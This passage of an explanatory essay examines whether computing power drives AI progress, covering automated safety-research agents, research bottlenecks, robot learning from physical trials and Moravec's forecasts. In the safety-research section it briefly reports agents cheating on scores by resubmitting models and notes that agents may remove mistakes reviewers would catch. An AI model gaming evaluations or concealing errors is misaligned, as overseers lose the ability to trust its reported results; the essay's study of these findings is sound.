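A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one test scored zero. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how success is measured. These methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

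For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas, after spending up to eight hours on each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is unfair to the people, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

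The agents succeeded mostly by refining known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, taken from the literature. The agents closed 29% of the gap with the literature review and 21% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

All of this was cheap because each trial was small. The next table shows what 150 trials would take if the agents ran five at a time and chips cost $2 per hour.

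| One trial | Time for 150 trials | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes on one chip | 15 hours | $150 |
| One day on 100 chips | 30 days | $720,000 |
| 47 days on 10,000 chips (a run of 10²⁵ FLOP) | 3.9 years | $3.4 billion |

An agent can't get through the last row just by coding quickly or cleverly. It has to use small tests to predict the results of large ones, and the evidence that this works for agents' discoveries is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

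In one early test on a more realistic model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures come from automated conversations that test for the same ten behaviours, so the agent could optimise for what the test measured. Chen and colleagues expect the loop to slow down on harder problems, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

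### Research that has no score

AlphaEvolve, the speedrun and the safety study all depend on people deciding in advance what counts as success. Experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). A badly chosen score also encourages cheating. Of 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues checked, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

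Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that no program could score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The questions were how to control the personas that a language model can adopt and how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model built for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the language model and further credit for chips.

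The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after the few it tried had failed.

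The agents left plenty of resources unused, including about 60% of their credit for the language model. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, often after a test too small to be conclusive. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts later did, and the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft in fifteen rounds. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. More computing power would have helped them little, because they didn't know which experiments were worth a larger test.

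Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. A second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. But both agents are older than the best current ones, and Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model judged the models' suggestions better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

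Anthropic argues that agents don't need much taste to speed up AI research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. This is close to Moravec's view, and Anthropic adds that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments one can run and how fast. But rare ideas can account for most of the gain. In the measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer alone produced 72% of the doublings in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the answer.

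### What slows the companies down now

Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Reviewing code has become a bottleneck because people can't read it as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

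The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how much faster it gets. If writing code is half of AI research and becomes eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Anthropic believes that setting the direction, the part that still needs people, is less than a tenth of the work. If it is 5%, research could become 20 times as fast, but only if everything else became instant. That includes waiting for experiments, and an agent can't make a three-month training run finish in a day.

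Checking results is harder than checking code. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes automated research projects at Arcadia Impact. Each project produced a couple of hundred sets of changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that mistakes are likely to be ones human reviewers miss, because an agent under pressure to satisfy its reviewers first removes the mistakes they would catch. Anthropic's account of the project on weak supervisors concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

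Agents also use computing power themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't have been above 1% at the start, and OpenAI didn't say what it is now. If it is now large, the agents are competing with the experiments for chips. According to Anthropic, if agents ever take over all AI development, its pace will depend entirely on the supply of computing power and on how fast the agents find ways to use less of it.

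### Has progress as a whole sped up?

Anthropic says that AI already makes it move "much faster". It cites outside evidence that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, rather than every seven as before. The trend has sped up, but AI agents aren't necessarily the cause. Leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff each year, and the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold. METR adds that such trends lag behind events, since a speed-up in research shows up only once the resulting model is finished.

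Direct estimates of the agents' contribution rely heavily on people's judgments of their own work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI has claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this.

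The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining progress was a 15% rise in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Over 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about elevenfold:

e^(0.15 × 16) ≈ 11

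A fourfold gain gives their estimate of 9% per point, and a twofold gain gives only 4%. Research can be much faster than it would be without AI, as Anthropic says, even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

But the average may hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of those 16 points, the rate over those eight would be 17% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

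They also expect agents to cause "growth spurts" that end when the easy improvements run out. If a program runs at half a chip's peak speed, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work where tests need little computing power, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new networks, where tests need much more. A company's agents could therefore achieve dramatic results for a year, after which further improvements would need bigger experiments or better ideas.

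## Trial and error with physical robots

A company with enough chips can test many versions of a program at once. Testing a robot also takes an arm, an object to pick up and time for the arm to move, and somebody may have to put the object back. Motors and grippers wear out, so robots that were identical when new soon behave differently. Faster computers don't remove these limits, which makes robots a hard case for the view that computing power sets the pace of progress.

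Rare faults take especially long to find. Moravec reported that customers rejected factory robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they would forgive one mistake in six months. Suppose that mistakes happen at random at a steady rate. To be 95% confident that a robot averages at least six months between mistakes, its maker has to watch it for 18 months without seeing one:

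chance of no mistake in 18 months, at an average of one every 6 = e^(−18/6) ≈ 5%

The maker could also run 18 robots for a month, but any major change to the software means starting the test again.

### Five hours to cover 30 metres

By 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, could find its way around obstacles, but it took five hours to cover 30 metres. Its computer ran at roughly 1 MIPS. If calculation took up all five hours, a 1,000 MIPS computer would have needed 18 seconds. So a shortage of computing power once limited physical trials too, because researchers could watch only a few runs a day. Once the computer can calculate as fast as the robot can drive, more computing power lets the robot examine its surroundings more carefully but doesn't make the run any faster.

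Moravec's best example of faster progress is Navlab V, an experimental car from Carnegie Mellon University. As he wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, the car crossed the United States from Washington, D.C., to San Diego in October 1995, steering itself more than 95% of the time with a 25 MIPS laptop. The route is about 2,700 miles, so a person may have steered for up to 135 miles.

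Removing that person took much longer. In 2005 several driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA contest, and in 2007 several drove in city traffic for half a day. Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that by mid-2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco, with staff who can step in remotely. But in May it had stopped driving on freeways, the easiest kind of road for Navlab V, after several safety incidents. Computers became many thousands of times faster in those 31 years, so slow computers can't have been the only obstacle. Engineers also had to wait for rare situations to occur before they could learn from them.

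Moravec had told Hanson that he was counting on a commercial robot industry to supply this kind of experience. Some factory robots worked for years without a fault because their makers had fixed the most common failure, then the next most common, and so on. But this method had worked only on prearranged routes, and only about 10,000 mobile robots were in use worldwide. Moravec thought robots that could find their own way would sell much better, and that the income would pay for more developers. He helped found a company, Seegrid, which had sold its first dozen warehouse robots by late 2007.

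Selling many robots doesn't by itself produce useful trials. Brooks says that a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, yet he knows of no laboratory robot that can get around almost any ordinary home. Moravec had described the Roomba, the best known of these cleaners, as a simple machine that moves at random and senses only what is right next to it. A robot like that can clean floors for years and record little that would help anyone build a better robot.

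### Fourteen arms and 800,000 grasps

Researchers can also run many robots at once. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms try to pick household objects out of bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. A single arm would have needed between one year and a little over two.

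A neural network used the camera image to estimate the chance that a given movement would end in a successful grasp. Before each movement, the program scored 64 candidates, generated 64 more that resembled the best six, and repeated this for three rounds in all. It therefore searched by trial and error on the computer before every physical trial. The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10–30% of the time. The researchers retrained the network four times during the two months, and by the end about 70% of attempts succeeded.

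The task was unusually convenient to repeat because dropped objects fell back into the bin, whose sloping sides kept them out of the corners. The program could judge success by checking how far the gripper had closed and by comparing pictures taken before and after it let go. People only had to switch on the system and occasionally swap the objects. By contrast, a robot that practises folding shirts needs a person or another robot to crumple them again.

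To see how much the number of trials mattered, Levine and colleagues retrained the network on the earlier parts of their data.

| Share of the attempts used | Failure rate on unfamiliar objects |
| --- | --- |
| One eighth | 47.5% |
| One quarter | 36.7% |
| One half | 25.0% |
| All | 17.5% |

A hand-designed grasping program failed 50.8% of the time on the same test. On average, each doubling of the data removed about 28% of the failures. At that rate, reaching a 1% failure rate would take more than 300 million attempts, or about 65 years with the same arms. This is a very rough extrapolation, because each figure comes from only 120 grasps and the later attempts were longer and more successful than the early ones. But it explains why companies looked for other sources of trials.

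Researchers can reuse recordings of physical trials, and Levine and colleagues trained several networks on the same attempts. *QT-Opt*, a later grasping system, still used over 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), which also describes methods that learn from stored recordings without any new trials. However, Levine and colleagues expected their network to do badly on shelves or with a very different robot, because every recorded attempt came from similar arms above a flat surface. Researchers trying a new kind of hand may have to collect much of the data again.

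### Trials inside a computer

A simulated robot doesn't wear out, and a program can instantly put back whatever it drops. A computer that runs 4,000 simulated robots at once, at normal speed, produces 4,000 hours of experience every hour, or about 35 million a year. Simulation replaces physical trials with computation, so computing power could again determine the pace of progress.

This works well for walking. Roboticists have trained controllers on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. Adding more kinds of body did more to help the controllers manage unfamiliar ones than adding data on a few bodies did.

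Simulation works much less well for handling objects. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that contact between a gripper and an object keeps changing, that both surfaces bend slightly, and that friction depends on microscopic irregularities. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots that learn in simulation therefore often fail with real objects, even when the simulation looks lifelike.

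More computing power would allow a more detailed simulation, but somebody would still have to find out how slippery the glass is. Hanson similarly objected that a faster computer can't make up for missing knowledge. Moravec, who saw part of the difficulty, expected later robots to rehearse tasks in simulation, but thought that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers and robots sent out to gather experience.

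### Recordings first, then practice

Most new robot models begin by learning from recordings of people. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and produces movements. It usually learns by imitating people who controlled a robot remotely. A model that only imitates can't do much better than those people, and its small errors build up as it drifts into situations they never demonstrated.

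At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, added practice. They first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A robot then attempted a task, people marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes an expert took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from the results to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The researchers used it to score each action:

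advantage = reward over the next few steps + estimated value afterwards − estimated value before

In a simplified version, each step subtracts one point, and the value is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. Suppose the prediction is 100 steps, and ten steps later it is 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot did better than predicted. If it had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 130, the advantage would have been −40. The researchers trained the model on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and then prompted it for good ones.

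On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The robots improved through their own trial and error, but people still had to discover the training method. A method that learns from fewer attempts also lets researchers test their ideas sooner.

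The company's next model makes more use of data from other robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on recordings from many robots, including failed attempts, and on videos of people. Simply mixing these would teach a model to average good and bad performances, so they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. A user could then ask for a fast, top-quality performance with no mistakes. The model folded T-shirts on a robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. If other groups can repeat this, a new robot body won't always need a new set of trials.

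### How long one robot would need

A company called Generalist AI gathers far more experience than its own robots could supply. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces. A single robot running day and night would need

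270,000 ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 31 years

to record as much. The company was adding over 10,000 hours a week, which is what 250 people would record in 40-hour weeks.

Generalist's own figures suggest that data still limits robotics, although the company claimed it no longer does. Generalist said its computers could take in 6.85 years of experience per day of training, enough to get through the whole dataset in four and a half days. People collecting 10,000 hours of data a week would need 27 weeks to gather that much, about 40 times as long.

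Computing power still matters for choosing a design. A full pass through the company's data took four and a half days, so it could make about 80 in a year, which might not be enough to test every promising network. Small networks weren't good enough, because those with a billion parameters soon stopped improving as training went on, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. The company could compare many designs without a robot by measuring how well each predicted recorded movements. In blind tests on real robots, more training data also led to more successful work, so predicting recorded movements seems to be a useful test.

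By April 2026 the dataset had grown to half a million hours, which would take one robot 57 years of nonstop operation to collect. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the first stage of training used only recordings from cheap devices worn by people, with no robot data. The model then needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
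| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These success rates are good evidence that experience from people can replace a lot of practice on robots, though GEN-1 also had more computing power and better methods than GEN-0. The company chose the tasks, and it says that others it tried did not reach 99%. Even 99% is far from Moravec's standard. A robot that takes 12 seconds to fold a box could attempt 2,400 in eight hours and would get about 24 wrong.

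### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, collected in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

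This estimate assumes that people will never collect data faster and that robots need as much of it as language models do, and he didn't mean it as a forecast. Generalist already collects 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 60 years of data per year. At that pace, it would need almost 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data, but if it doubled its pace every year, it would need about 11. In the last of those years, more than 200,000 people would have to make recordings full time, which would be very expensive but not impossible.

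Recordings of people may also be less useful than recordings of robots. Goldberg argues that robots need video combined with the exact commands sent to their motors. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably work out precise finger movements from it. GEN-1 suggests that an hour of robot data can make up for some of what is missing, at least on simple tasks.

Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and expects general learning methods to work best eventually. Until then, he would combine them with older engineering methods, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data while they work. At Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, machines have sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. That comes to about 500 packages an hour for each machine. Each machine drops a few packages an hour, a failure rate below 1%,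 and a person helps when this happens. This is close to what Moravec hoped for, but so far only for one narrow job.

Goldberg and Euchner (2026) returned to the argument in January in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. Other roboticists remain divided, and The Robot Report describes a heated debate between those who want to collect more data and those who want more engineering. Both sides need physical trials but disagree about whether most of them should happen before or after robots become useful.

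### A match and a numb fingertip

Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which he published in September 2025, describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Most robot training data includes nothing like the information these receptors provide.

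He adds that speech, image and text systems all learned from signals that people already knew how to capture, store and play back. For example, engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs, so that telephone companies could carry more calls on one wire. Nobody has done this for touch. If he is right, more video and more computing power won't produce human dexterity, because the recordings don't capture touch.

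The woman in the match videos still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, so touch may make a skill faster and easier to learn without being essential to it. However, she had learned the skill with normal hands and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Robots can also do useful work without human dexterity. Generalist says that its wearable devices give smoother recordings than remote control, partly because people who control a robot remotely can't feel the forces involved. But the devices don't necessarily record the forces that the wearer feels.

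*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives a more general reply, calling it "false comfort" to rely in robotics on the saying that what people find easy, such as seeing and walking, is hard for machines. Computer vision also seemed very hard until about 2012, when performance improved sharply. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, but the breakthrough had to wait until researchers started using GPUs. That supports Moravec's view of computing power, but researchers in 2012 could also download millions of pictures. A sudden breakthrough in robotics would need a similar supply of physical experience, or a method that doesn't need it.

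Brooks also doubts that physical trials will become cheap. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines which lift real loads might become four times cheaper at most. Suppose a test costs $100 in computing and $100 in robot time. After the price of computing has halved ten times, the computing costs 10 cents, but the robot still costs at least $25. The test is then at most eight times cheaper, while a test that needs only a computer is a thousand times cheaper. Further progress in chips would barely change the price of a robot trial after that.

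### Robots in late 2026

The strongest recent claims come from the companies that built the robots. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that controls whole humanoids "from feet to fingertips" and another that adapts to a completely new robot body using a few hours of data. Generalist has since presented GEN-1.5, which it says can learn a task within seconds of seeing a demonstration. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the company offered no independent validation and didn't specify the tasks or the hardware.

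| Robots | Result | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars, 2005 and 2007 | Desert course and half a day of city traffic | The organisers of public contests |
| Waymo's taxis | Regular service in several cities, with remote help | Passengers and city authorities |
| Ambi's sorting machines | Over 100 million packages | Customers, though the figures come from a co-founder |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | 13 hours of making espresso | The company |
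| GEN-1 | 99% success on three tasks | The company |
| Google DeepMind's humanoids | Whole-body control | The company |

The systems that outsiders can watch every day do one kind of job, and people help them when they get stuck. The more versatile robots have mostly appeared in demonstrations, which can leave out the failures. Even an honest run of successes can make a robot look more reliable than it is. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row, but a robot that fails on 3% of shirts would complete a run of 86 about once in every 14 tries.

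Brooks calls many of the humanoid demonstrations "humanoid theater". The homes in them have wide, clear paths and no people walking around. He doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030. He also looked for solid demonstrations of a robot reliably helping an old person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, and found none. Brooks runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. But makers of humanoids could answer him by letting outsiders choose the home and count the failures.

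## Forecasts built on the claim and how they have fared

People who believe that computing power sets the pace of AI can use that claim to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing power it needs, project when falling prices will make that much affordable, and add some years for developing the software.

years until the hardware is affordable = log₂(power needed ÷ power affordable now) × doubling time

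date of AI = date of the hardware + lag for the software

Forecasters rely on the claim about trial and error only when they choose the lag. Brain size and chip prices don't show how hard it is to find the right program. A forecaster who allows only a short lag assumes that researchers will find the program soon after they can afford to test the candidate programs.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, worked through the steps with round numbers. He put the brain at a million PDP-10s. For $10 million one could buy a scientific computer 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so 10,000 of those would match a brain, at a cost of $100 billion. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate it would fall 10,000-fold in 20 years:

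$100 billion ÷ 10,000 = $10 million

The hardware would therefore be affordable by the end of the century. Moravec admitted that people disagreed about how long the programs would take, and wrote that researchers couldn't yet do many critical experiments because their computers were too small and slow.

He based the date for the software on an analogy with evolution. The steps from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to us each took about 300 million years. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, by his reckoning, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected another 30-year step to bring "truly smart machines by 2010". That date did not depend on chip prices. If prices had fallen half as fast, the hardware would have become affordable in 2018, but the forecast for the software would still have been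 2010.

### Moravec's dates

Moravec went through the exercise many times. The table combines his publications with Moravec's own account, from 2004, of how his expectations had changed.

| Made in | Operations per second for a brain | Forecast | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | Enough power in about ten years | An effort like the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars |
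| 1978 | 10¹² | Affordable hardware by 2000, truly smart machines by 2010 | Prices keep falling tenfold every five years |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | Enough power in a supercomputer in about 20 years | As much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Enough power in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | The price trend continues |
| 1991 | 10¹³ | Reptile-like robots in 2000–2010, human-like reasoning in 2030–2040 | Robots sell well enough to pay for their development |
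| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Enough power in cheap machines in the 2020s | The price trend continues |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Lizard-like robots by 2010, human-level ones by 2040 | Robots sell well enough to pay for their development |

The forecast from the mid-1970s can't be scored, because nobody paid for an AI programme on the scale of Apollo. It may not have been absurd. Moravec wrote in 2004 that a workstation running at 1 MIPS cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s, so a million of them would have cost tens of billions, though bare chips were far cheaper. But his later trouble with the Connection Machine suggests that getting a million processors to work together would have been very hard.

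Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, and his predicted date for intelligent machines moved later too. In 1978 he expected them in 2010, and by 2008 he expected them in 2040, which was still 32 years away. Almost all of that shift happened before 1991. He told *Wired* in 1995 that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions, and he was still giving 2040 in 2008.

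His early optimism was fairly ordinary. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed histories of the field and got the impression that some of the first AI researchers had expected human-level machines within a couple of decades.

### Did the hardware arrive?

Scoring the hardware depends on what counts as an operation. Moravec's example in Scientific American was a sum with ten-digit numbers. An ordinary processor works through such instructions one after another in each of its cores. A graphics chip does thousands of sums at once, but it is fast only when a program can use that many, and it is fastest with short, imprecise numbers. The table uses the makers' peak speeds, except for the third row and the idealised processor in the first.

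| Machine | Operations per second | Multiple of the 1988 figure (10¹³) | Multiple of the 1998 figure (10¹⁴) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop processor with 16 cores at 5 GHz, four instructions per cycle | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, seven-digit numbers | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| The same card at 25% utilisation | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| H100, 16-digit numbers | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 3.4 | 0.34 |
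| H100, two- or three-digit numbers | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 99 | 9.9 |

The graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599. It comfortably beats the 1988 forecast, even when it spends three quarters of its time waiting. It is slightly too slow for the 1998 forecast at its peak and about five times too slow in practice, though a few years of the 2020s remain. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate", which seems right. The same method worked less well for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023. The card is about 240 times too slow for that.

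Memory is further behind. In 1998 Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes, about a four-thousandth of that. A hobbyist could buy 100 terabytes of disk, but the card would process data faster than it could read it from the disk.

Moravec's dates also depended on a type of chip he hadn't planned for. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he thought the first useful robots would almost certainly have "quite conventional computers" for minds, perhaps ten processors with some special circuits to help them. Conventional processors have improved slowly. The home computer of 2008 did 10,000 MIPS and the processor in the table does 320,000, a gain of five doublings in 18 years, or one every 3.6 years. At this rate, an ordinary processor would reach 10⁸ MIPS in about 2056. The forecast did well because people found a use for graphics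 chips in AI and then spent enormous sums on improving them.

The next table shows how much the doubling time matters. It starts from the home computer of 2008, which needed to become 10,000 times faster. That takes 13.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Brain-level home computer | If Moravec's estimate of the brain is ten times too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2021 | 2025 |
| 18 months | 2028 | 2033 |
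| 2 years | 2035 | 2041 |
| 3 years | 2048 | 2058 |

Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years, which corresponds to a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Slower growth makes the date later, and it means that any error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the date by more years.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Readers still disagree about what Moravec forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The book predicts 10 trillion operations a second before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. (In 2004 he remembered the personal computer's price as $10,000.) The supercomputer date was, if anything, too late. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintoshes, for about $6 million, and measured over 10 trillion operations a second.

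Readers who base Moravec's forecast on supercomputers say he predicted human-level AI for 2010 and was wrong. *Hans Moravec*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, records that the blog's author, Scott Alexander, read him this way in 2022. Others base the forecast on personal computers and get 2028. Some readers take the book's passage on "human equivalence in 40 years" to mean intelligent machines, while others take it to mean only the computing power to run them. The book also predicts that machines will surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038. That forecast is about intelligence, and it is too early to judge.

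Moravec's own theory supports the later date. He believed that AI advances with the computers most researchers can use, so he insisted to Hanson that a few supercomputers in weapons laboratories made no difference. By that standard, 2010 was never his date for AI. But the theory has held up less well than the later date, because the leading AI systems came from companies that train on tens of thousands of chips at once, not on personal computers. If the largest affordable machine is the one that matters, the hardware was ready by 2004 and the software took at least another 18 years.

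*New York* magazine published a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans in July 2026. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the profile, Kagan-Kans called Moravec's emphasis on computing power brilliant and concluded that the prediction was accurate. But he thought the method was poor, because Moravec's estimates of old computers' power were crude, his estimate of the brain's was dubious, and computing power has not grown along a straight line since 1988. Moravec now follows AI mainly by talking to ChatGPT. Asked whether the forecast still held, he said that things were more or less on course and that it wouldn't take that long.

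It is too early to call the prediction correct, because 2028 is two years away. An accurate date would also be weak support for the theory if the method behind it was flawed, since errors can cancel out. For example, Moravec may have underestimated the brain's computing power and overestimated the importance of the personal computer, which would push the date in opposite directions.

He was wrong about how people would build the machines. Infobae reports that he expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed parts, and regarded the neural networks that Geoffrey Hinton was studying a few doors away at Carnegie Mellon as a dead end. In 1991 he listed neural nets among the fads that give a nice demonstration and then get stuck on real problems. But he had always said that nobody could know the design in advance and that computing power would let people find it, so their success with a design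 he had dismissed counts for his general view more than against it.

### The lizard that didn't come

Moravec's forecast for robots is the clearest test of the lag, because he named both the computing power they needed and the chores they would do. He wrote in Scientific American that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people with the mind of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He put the power needed at 20,000 MIPS. In 2008, a few high-end desktop computers already reached 50,000 MIPS, and a $1,099 laptop reached 10,000.

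So the computing power was available before the deadline. In late 2026, companies have shown robots folding laundry and making coffee, but people still can't buy a robot that reliably does simple chores in almost any home. The software is at least 16 years late by a standard he set only two years before the deadline, and computers have become much faster in the meantime.

The requirement had also grown while the forecast date stayed the same. In 1991 Moravec thought a reptile-like robot needed a billion operations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, which ordinary computers passed around 2000. By 2008 he had raised that estimate twentyfold. He may simply have learned from experiments, which is how trial and error should work, but the forecast can't be proved wrong if the estimate rises each time the hardware arrives.

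His forecasts for later robot generations look more accurate. He expected robots in 2010–2020 to learn from built-in signals of pleasure and pain. In his example, a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef gradually switches to its other hand. In 2020–2030, robots would rehearse such a job many times in simulation before doing it. Laboratories now train robots with rewards and in simulation, as in the work on laundry and walking. The methods arrived roughly when he expected, but in laboratories and without the mass market he expected to pay for them.

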